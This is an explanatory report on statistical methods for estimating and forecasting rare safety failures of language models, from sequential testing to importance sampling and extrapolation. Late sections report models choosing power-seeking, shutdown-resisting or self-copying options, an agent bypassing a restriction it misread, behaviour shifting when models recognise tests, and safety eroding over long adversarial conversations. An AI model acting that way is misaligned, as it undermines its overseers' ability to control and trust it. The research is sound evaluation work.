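The results from the first 60,000 infants didn't meet the final condition, so Merck enrolled about 10,000 more. Heyse and colleagues estimate that a fixed-size trial would have needed about 85,000. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 who received the placebo. RotaTeq met both conditions, and the relative risk, adjusted for the trial's design, was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4.

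The final interval was still wide. Its upper limit, a relative risk of 6.4, would have meant about eight extra cases per 10,000 infants, several times RotaShield's estimated risk. The trial never reached a stopping boundary, which is better evidence that the vaccine didn't share RotaShield's pattern of risk. In the simulations, a harmless vaccine was six to ten times as likely to finish without reaching a boundary as one with that pattern.

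Researchers found a smaller risk from RotaTeq only after it was on the market. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) used data on 507,874 first doses and estimated 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.2. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused half a case in the whole trial. Yen and colleagues report that earlier US studies had found no increase, and that experts judged that the benefits of vaccination outweighed the risk.

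A study can fail to rule out a large relative increase in risk and still suggest that any absolute increase is small. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* (Bhandari, Antony and colleagues, 2020) reported no increased risk from an Indian vaccine, although its interval for the relative risk went up to 5.28. It found only three confirmed cases of intussusception within three weeks of about 970,000 first and second doses. Even if the vaccine had caused all three, that would be about three detected cases per million doses.

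### Checking results before the test is finished

AI testers who watch results arrive may also be tempted to stop as soon as a difference becomes significant. Each check adds another chance of a false positive. If two models are equally safe and testers run an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level after each fifth of the runs, they will find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time. With ten checks, this rises to about 19%.

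Group-sequential tests prevent this by using stricter thresholds. Stuart Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every check, a p-value of about 0.016 when there are five. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 by the last check. Both keep the overall risk of a false result at 5%.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to models that process images and text. When two models' average scores differed by more than two points, testing usually stopped after at most 40% of the examples. In a simulated decision about whether to replace a model, the new one had to be at least two points better, and the method used 63% of the examples on average. The method assumes that the test statistic is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for average scores over thousands of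 examples but not for a comparison that depends on five severe failures.

Always-valid tests let testers stop at any time, without planning the number of checks in advance. Many use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The bettor starts with one unit, and at a significance level of 0.05, testers reject the hypothesis if the winnings reach 1/0.05, or 20. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that the test remains valid even if testing stops because the testing budget ran out.

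For severe failures, the null hypothesis could be that a new model is no worse than the old one. Testers run both equally often, and the bettor expects a share $q$ of the failures to come from the new model. After $b$ failures by the new model and $a$ by the old one, the winnings are

$$E = (2q)^b\,\bigl(2(1-q)\bigr)^a.$$

If $q$ is 0.9, each failure by the new model multiplies the winnings by 1.8, and each failure by the old one cuts them to a fifth. Five failures by the new model and none by the old bring the winnings to 18.9, just short of the required 20, and a sixth brings them to 34. An ordinary one-sided test would be significant at five, so being able to check after every run requires one more failure here. A more cautious bet, with $q$ at two thirds, would require 11 failures against none.

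*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a test based on likelihood ratios like these is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s without its rule for accepting the null hypothesis early.

### Testing for many types of failure

A safety evaluation may compare two models on ten types of severe failure at once. If the models are equally safe on all ten and each test has a 5% risk of a false result, the chance of at least one false result is up to 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each type has to reach a p-value of 0.005. For a rare failure, that means one model must have eight failures to the other's none, instead of five to none.

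Holm's correction is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *PresenceBench* used it for its safety comparisons, and the correction raised the p-value of 0.116 to 0.579.

In its results for individual models, DeepSeek's model had eight safety failures in 90 cases and OpenAI's had none. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.007, but this needs correcting because the pair is the most extreme of the six possible pairs among four models. Multiplying by six gives 0.04, which is still below 0.05. However, cases from the same scenario aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies.

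Some evaluations don't correct for multiple comparisons. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* omits the correction on the grounds that it had one main hypothesis and its comparisons of individual models were exploratory. It also presents the fact that five of the six models changed in the same direction as stronger evidence than any single comparison. That pattern is weak evidence by itself, because at least five of six models would change in a predicted direction 11% of the time by chance. The main result, from 1,200 runs in each group, was much stronger.

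The right correction also depends on the claim. A developer that tests ten types of failure and announces an improvement on whichever type shows the best result needs a strict correction. A developer that promises to release a model only if it is shown to be no worse on each type needs no correction, because a model that is worse on any type would still have to pass the test for that type. Merck's choice to accept more false alarms may be sensible when the aim is to detect possible harm, particularly if an alarm only leads to more tests.

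### Comparing successive model versions

A developer could adapt the RotaTeq design to compare a new model version with the old one. Before testing, the developer would set the final condition and the maximum number of runs. Testers would run both versions equally often on fresh prompts, with the same grader and surrounding software. Reviewers who didn't know which version had failed would confirm each severe failure, and testers would update an always-valid test for harm after each confirmation.

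The final condition largely determines how many runs are needed. If both versions fail severely once in 10,000 runs, 40,000 runs of each will produce eight failures in total on average. As in the vaccine trial, an even split would rule out a tenfold increase, but most developers would want to rule out a much smaller one. Ruling out a doubling, at the 5% level and with 80% power, takes about 55 failures in total, or about 275,000 runs of each version.

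When releases are frequent, comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss a gradual rise in the failure rate. Suppose the rate starts at 1 in 10,000 and rises 20% with each release. No practical test is likely to detect a single increase of that size, so each version could pass as "not significantly worse". After five releases, the failure rate would be about 2.5 times the original. Developers can catch this drift by also comparing each version with a fixed older one, as long as they can still run the older version.

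Developers also choose each release from several candidates, which can make the chosen one look safer than it is. If ten candidates each have a true severe failure rate of 3 in 10,000 and each is run 10,000 times, there is a 40% chance that at least one has no severe failures. A developer that picked that candidate would need to test it again on new prompts before comparing it with the previous version.

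## Estimating failure rates too low to count directly

Counting failures directly takes more runs as failures get rarer. Estimating a failure rate with a standard error of about 30% of its value takes roughly ten failures, so testers need about a million runs if the model fails once in 100,000. Several newer methods need far fewer runs. Most of them estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model fails in one run on a fixed input.

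### Repeating the same request thousands of times

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and at temperature 1 it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Safety benchmarks often grade a single reply produced by greedy decoding.

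In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single greedy reply can miss. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests that made no attempt to get around safeguards. For each request, they collected one greedy reply and 10,000 randomly sampled ones, and had another language model grade them all.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
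|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply, not the share of replies that were harmful. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure in 10,000 samples. If it does, it counts the same as a request that fails half the time. Similarly, if the model never failed but the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 replies, about 63% of the requests would still appear to have failed. The threshold for harm was also fairly low, since one reply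 counted as harmful even though it offered only general steps for making a fake passport.

Two smaller studies repeated prompts fewer times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of a public benchmark. A shallow test used three replies per prompt at temperature 0. A deeper one used 100 replies at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Models that scored similarly in the shallow test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two in the deeper one, and the models' ranking changed.

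Taking more samples per prompt makes the estimate of the failure rate more precise and raises the share of prompts with at least one failure. It doesn't raise the expected share of replies that fail, although Broadwater concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate the failure rate.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices). Each model gave 20 replies per prompt, for a total of 70,080. A grader labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. The average was 24.9%, and it fell to 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals.

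Some of those changes came from the grader. For 154 prompts, one model gave identical replies with all five seeds at temperature 0, yet the grader gave mixed labels to the replies for nine of those prompts.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time, and recommends at least three replies per prompt. Agreement with the majority label is of little use for rare failures. If a prompt produces 19 refusals and one dangerous answer, the majority label is "refusal", so a test that samples only refusals counts as correct.

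### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling is an old statistical method for getting more failures out of fewer runs. Testers run an altered version of the model that fails more often. They then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to write that reply, compared with the altered one. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are replies from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

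$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model writes exactly that reply, and $q(x_i)$ is the same probability for the altered model. Testers compute $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ by multiplying each model's probabilities for the reply's tokens. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can write every failing reply that the original can.

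Suppose that the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 runs and the altered model gives it once in five. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. If the altered model fails in 100 of 500 runs, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{100 \times 0.0005}{500} = 0.0001,$$

which is the true rate. Five hundred runs of the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures at all, and matching the precision of this estimate would take about 1.25 million.

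Real savings are much smaller, because a failure can take many forms and the altered model doesn't make them all more common by the same factor. Suppose that the harmful information can come as a direct answer or inside a story:

| Form of the failure | Original model | Altered model | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 0.0001 |
| Inside a story | 8 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 |

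The true failure rate is still 10 in 100,000. In 500 runs, the altered model gives about 100 direct answers, but there is a 61% chance that it never tells the story. If it never does, the estimate is 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. If it tells the story exactly once, the estimate is 18 in 100,000. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but most single tests would give estimates that are far too low. The testers would see no sign of the error in their results, because 100 failures with identical weights look like a precise measurement.

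Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They also note that small differences build up over a long reply, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If every ratio were 1.05, the product after 100 tokens would be about 130. A few replies with very large weights can then determine the whole estimate.

Altering the model more strongly produces more failures but also moves it further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of their requests to choose how strongly to alter each model, looking for the setting whose estimates varied least.

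### What the estimates show for harmful requests

Angell and colleagues' estimates from 1,000 replies by the altered model mostly matched direct counts from 10,000 replies by the original. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates around 1 in 10,000. It also helped measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, especially when these were rare.

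That comparison left out requests with no failures in the direct count, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at rates far below 1 in 10,000. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible direct count could check. That estimate may be right, or it may be wrong because the altered model never wrote the form of answer that Phi-4 would have given.

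The estimates also changed greatly when a request was reworded. A language model reworded each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to get past safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, but direct sampling confirmed that it was large. In a test of 100 requests with 100 samples per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings, and predicting failures on unseen requests also requires a model of how risk varies between requests.

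### Other ways to reach very rare events

Yang and colleagues train the altered model to make a chosen event more frequent while keeping the weights as even as possible. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million in which particular tokens appeared in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training is counted.

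Those events are convenient because researchers can work out their true probabilities independently, which they can't do for most harmful behavior. The estimates were rough. With 128 samples each on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can hide a real failure, while overestimates waste auditors' time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should consider these consequences when they compare methods.

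Testers can also leave the model unaltered, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many replies and pause them at set points, where they copy partial replies that seem to be heading toward a failure and drop some of the others. The copies share the weight of the reply they came from, so ten copies of a partial reply with a weight of 1/100 have a weight of 1/1,000 each. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the replies that failed.

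This estimate is correct on average even if the testers guess badly which partial replies are promising, though bad guesses make it less precise. Testers can also reuse the same replies if they later change the definition of a failure, whereas an altered model may be suited only to the old definition. Liu and colleagues' method still requires access to the model's internals, because it uses the model's activations to guess where a reply is heading.

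*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a third approach, which repeatedly makes small changes to existing replies and favors versions closer to the rare event. Yang and colleagues tested this approach on events with known probabilities and found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, though they were comparing it with their own method.

### Extrapolating from an altered model

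Toxicologists often give animals high doses of a chemical and extrapolate to the low doses that people receive. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) used a similar method on Qwen 3 4B in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*. They measured how often several blends of the model and a less safe version complied with harmful requests. Across the blends, the logarithm of this rate followed a roughly straight line, which they extended to estimate the original model's rate.

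Their method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, they scored it on how well it separated requests the model answered at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never answered, so a method could score well by ranking requests correctly even if its estimated rates were wrong.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that needs only one point on the line. ALE starts from two versions of a model, one from before some safety training and one from after it. A number $\alpha$ describes how far a model is from that training. It is −1 for the version after training, 0 for the version before, and positive for altered models with higher failure rates.

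ALE uses ungraded replies at many values of $\alpha$ to calculate how far each altered model's output has moved from the earlier version's. It then picks a value $\alpha^*$ at which failures should be common but the line should not yet have started to flatten. Graders label 1,024 new replies at that value. If $m$ of $n$ replies fail, the estimated failure rate there is $\hat P_* = m/n$.

The same failures also give the slope. The failure rate $P(\alpha)$ is the sum of the probabilities $p_\alpha(y)$ of all failing replies $y$, and differentiating its logarithm gives

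$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y)\;\middle|\; y \text{ fails}\right].$$

In words, the slope of the line is the average rate at which the log probabilities of failing replies change with $\alpha$. Testers can calculate this from the token probabilities of the failures they have already sampled. With $\hat s$ as the estimated slope, the failure rate at any other point $\beta$ on the line is

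$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}.$$

In one of the study's test cases, 124 of 1,024 replies (12.1%) failed at $\alpha^* = 4.5$. If the slope were 1.8 (an invented figure), the estimate for the safer version would be $0.121\,e^{-5.5\times1.8}$, or about 6 in a million. With a slope of 1.6, it would be 18 in a million. A modest error in the slope can therefore triple the estimate, and so can an undetected bend in the line.

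### How accurate ALE was

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on insecure code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. They used 41 targets, each a combination of a model version and a coding task. In 29 targets, the model completed a single expression, such as one that compares secret tokens, where a plain comparison can leak information through its running time. In the other 12, it wrote whole functions from the security benchmark CWEval. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of the 41 targets, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

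Every target had at least five directly counted failures, so the result covers only failures common enough to count. A reference rate based on five failures is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that spans a factor of seven.

ALE mainly reduced the number of replies that needed grading. For the single expressions, it used about 14,300 graded replies, while importance sampling with a carefully chosen altered model used 56,100. But ALE's ungraded scan brought its total to 50,200 replies, so it is most useful when grading is expensive, for instance because people have to read each case.

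Importance sampling had the smaller typical error on single expressions, where each failure takes one form, but its estimates for whole functions were sometimes off by a factor of 20 or more. The table shows five of the 12 function targets. Overlap is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures. Estimates are shown as a ratio to the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match.

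| Target | Direct count per 100,000 | Overlap | ALE | Importance sampling on the same replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329, safer version | 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Task 502, safer version | 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Task 502, still later version | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Task 329, earlier version | 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Task 400, safer version | 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

ALE was closer to the direct count when overlap was low, and importance sampling was usually closer when overlap was high. But testers can't know the overlap without the direct count they were trying to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, though agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

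The direct counts in the two Task 502 rows also measured a flaw in the test, which only case review could reveal. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, all 13 failures came from code that loaded a file safely but didn't handle an error properly. This code failed the benchmark's security test without showing a vulnerability.

ALE's better results at low overlap don't guarantee that extrapolation will work there. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's article gives a counterexample. Suppose a model calls users "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the altered model often uses the first insult but almost never the second. Extrapolation would then put the rate of insults at 1 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

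### Predicting how many replies will be safe

Testers can predict how many replies a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one, instead of estimating a failure rate. For example, if replies are independent and one in 1,000 is unsafe, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 are all safe.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* describes how to predict a lower bound on the number of replies a model will generate to a new prompt before one is unsafe, without sampling any replies to that prompt. This is hard because many prompts produce no unsafe reply before testers run out of budget. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and the method borrows their techniques for survival data.

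Testers train a program to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many replies it will take to get an unsafe one. They then check its predictions on separate prompts, skipping some and sampling replies to the others up to a limit based on the program's prediction. They give the sampled prompts extra weight to represent the skipped ones. Finally, they adjust the predictions until the first unsafe reply comes earlier than predicted for only about 10% of prompts.

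In the experiment, Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions of 99,442 sentence openings, and a classifier labeled the toxic ones. The adjusted bounds held for close to 90% of new prompts at every sampling budget. A simpler scheme that ignored the prompt when setting the number of samples gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

This method needs only the model's replies, so it also works for models whose token probabilities are secret. It allows one reply to depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps revising a prompt. But new prompts have to come from the same source as the old ones. The 90% also applies to all prompts together, so testers can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds will hold.

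A 90% guarantee is also weak for severe failures, since one prompt in ten may fail sooner than predicted. The formal guarantee also includes a margin for error, so with 20,000 prompts for checking and a 5% risk that the guarantee itself fails, it covers at most about 87% of new prompts. By the same formula, a guarantee for 99.9% of new prompts would need more than 20 million prompts for checking.

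### Limits for large models and agents

Importance sampling and ALE both need the model's token probabilities and a suitable altered version of the model. Outside testers who use a model through a company's website or programming interface usually have neither. Developers could run these methods on their own models or give auditors the access to do so.

Most of the evidence comes from open models with eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than leading commercial ones. Angell and colleagues tested single replies without extended reasoning. They suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user. But an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in one run, which could make the method's weights extremely uneven.

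Importance sampling also doesn't reduce the error caused by false alarms. In the earlier example, the altered model gives harmless replies in 80% of runs and the original in 99.99%, so a harmless reply has an average weight of about 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one such reply in 500 runs, it adds 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true failure rate. People therefore need to check the flagged replies, starting with those that have the largest weights.

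Finally, testers have to define the failure before they can make it more common. They may learn nothing about an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong file by testing a model altered to refuse fewer harmful requests. These methods estimate how often a known failure occurs, so finding a failure that nobody has thought to look for requires a different kind of search.

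## Forecasting rare failures at the scale of real use

An elicitation probability describes one input, but a released model answers millions of inputs that no tester has tried. Forecasting methods use a small sample of inputs to predict failures across those millions.

### The arithmetic of volume

If a model fails severely once per million uses, a million uses bring one failure on average. The probability of at least one is

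$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

| Uses | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

This calculation needs only the average failure rate, but very different models can have the same average. In one model, every input might have an elicitation probability of one in a million. In another, one input in a million might always cause the failure while the others never do. Testers who measured elicitation probabilities precisely on 1,000 inputs would find the first model's risk on every input, but would almost certainly find nothing wrong with the second model.

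Real models are somewhere in between, so a forecast depends on how elicitation probabilities vary between inputs, and above all on the highest ones.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest inputs in a test to riskier ones that testers haven't seen. Testers first draw inputs from the same source as real use and estimate each one's elicitation probability $p$. They then convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

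$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37. Scores have no upper or lower limit, so extending a line through them never gives a probability above 1.

Next, testers rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 inputs, 0.1% of the inputs score as high as the top one and 1% score at least as high as the tenth. Testers fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares for the ten highest scores:

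$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$. The slope $a$ is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values approach one of three forms. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a location $\mu$ and a scale $\beta$, and its upper tail is

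$$S(\psi) = 1-e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta},$$

so $\log S$ is a line with slope $-1/\beta$. Jones and colleagues chose this form partly by analogy with the regular way that models improve with more training. They don't prove that elicitation scores follow it. If the true tail were heavier, the forecasts would eventually be too low.

To forecast, let $Q$ be the score that one input in $n$ exceeds. Then $S(Q) = 1/n$, and

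$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The paper's equation has $\log n - b$ instead of $\log n + b$, which appears to be a mistake. Finally, testers convert the score back to a probability with $p = e^{-e^{-Q}}$.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 inputs has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the tenth riskiest has one in 100 million, and the eight between them lie on the same line. The scores are −2.626 and −2.914, so

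$$a = \frac{\log 0.001-\log 0.01}{-2.626+2.914} \approx -8.00, \qquad b \approx -27.92.$$

For 100,000 inputs, $\log n$ is 11.51, which gives

$$Q = -\frac{11.51-27.92}{-8.00} \approx -2.05, \qquad p = e^{-e^{2.05}} \approx 0.0004.$$

With the sign as printed, the same line would give a probability of 99%.

| Number of inputs | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 1 in 100 million |
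| 1,000 (from the test) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 3 in 1,000 |

Small errors in the line grow as it is extended. If the line passed through 3.2 in a million at 1,000 inputs instead of one in a million, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would be six times as high.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. One is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among $n$ inputs, as in the table. It matters most when an attacker can find a good prompt and reuse it.

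Behavior frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Testers find it by solving for the $n$ at which the forecast reaches the threshold. In this example, about one input in 6.6 million would fail more than 1% of the time.

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ inputs once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

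Aggregate risk adds up many small risks, so it is the closest to the arithmetic of volume. If the line held for all inputs, aggregate risk would be about 0.3% for 100,000 uses and 3% for a million. About 96% of that risk would come from inputs riskier than any testers should expect to see in a sample of 1,000, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the extrapolation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

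Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to refuse and used it to write 100,000 prompts for each substance. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

For most experiments, the team chose one sentence containing key information about each substance and calculated the probability that the model would reply with exactly that sentence. This is fast, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words.

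The team used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to $-\log p$. This baseline therefore extrapolates from typical prompts rather than the riskiest ones.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
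| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The factors are geometric averages. The line tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error, whereas an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time.

Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A developer who makes a single forecast cannot tell whether it is in that 28%.

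Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the new method's average error from a factor of about 100 to a factor of about 20, but barely reduced the baseline's.

In a more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated the prompt's elicitation probability by counting the replies that contained a key term. It then made forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the team predicted this 75% of the time. However, a reply can contain the term without being useful, and most of these elicitation probabilities were far higher than one in a million.

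### Power-seeking choices and red-teaming

The same method can forecast failures that no attacker is trying to cause. Businesses that build on a model write system prompts to set its role and tone, and some of these prompts may make harmful choices more likely. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for domains such as sales and medicine.

They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. A question might ask whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown for updates. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the harmful option under a given system prompt.

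Forecasts of the highest such probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no test prompt had made the harmful choice the more likely one, the errors rose to 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. The forecasts were only slightly better than the baseline in these cases, which are the ones where a developer needs a forecast. The team cautions that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

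A third experiment used forecasts to plan red-team attacks. With a fixed budget, testers could buy many attack prompts from a cheap model or a tenth to a hundredth as many from a better one. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the options differed by more than a factor of 100, but the forecasts were little help when the difference was small.

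The study's forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many inputs as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of uses, but they had no data at that scale to check this.

### Forecasts for unseen wordings

Most of these experiments had the weakness of counting only one fixed sentence as the failure. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply. They reworded each of 309 harmful requests 25 ways, pooled the resulting 7,725 inputs, and used a random 30% to forecast risk in the other 70%.

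Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of inputs with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new inputs exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 1% of tested inputs exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new inputs will. The forecasts closely matched the results at several thresholds.

However, the random split put rewordings of almost every request in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that testers can forecast risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but it did not test forecasts for new subjects. The second group was also only 2.3 times as large as the first, so the forecasts needed little extrapolation.

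### Attackers who adapt and conversations that continue

In both studies, the test inputs and the later inputs came from the same source. No developer can guarantee that after release, because attackers adapt their prompts and share methods that work. If a correct forecast for ordinary use is one failure per million, and one use in 100,000 later comes from an attacker whose method works half the time, attacks add five failures per million. No extrapolation from ordinary inputs would include those failures.

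Long conversations can cause a similar mismatch. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a classifier labeled every reply as safe or unsafe.

Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%. The classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe later in the conversations, while the share of safe replies from the model kept falling. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions make further ones more likely, though they note that a user can still pursue the original aim with a harmless-looking follow-up question.

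These percentages come from only two requests and one unchecked classifier, so they are a poor guide to other cases. Some of the unsafe medical replies may also have been far from severe. But the drop is so large that a forecast based on opening messages could badly underestimate the risk in long conversations. If testers have a realistic sample of long conversations, they could instead treat the whole conversation up to each reply as the input.

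### Models that recognize a test

Even with the right inputs, a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. This could change every elicitation probability and still leave the plot a straight line, so a good fit would not reveal the change.

In November 2026, OpenAI researchers compared safety tests of agents with similar decisions in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The tests presented agents with warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas models that behave well when watched would be expected to do better in the tests.

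Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed their success rates substantially. A false description moved the rates in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might bypass a restriction that it would respect in real use.

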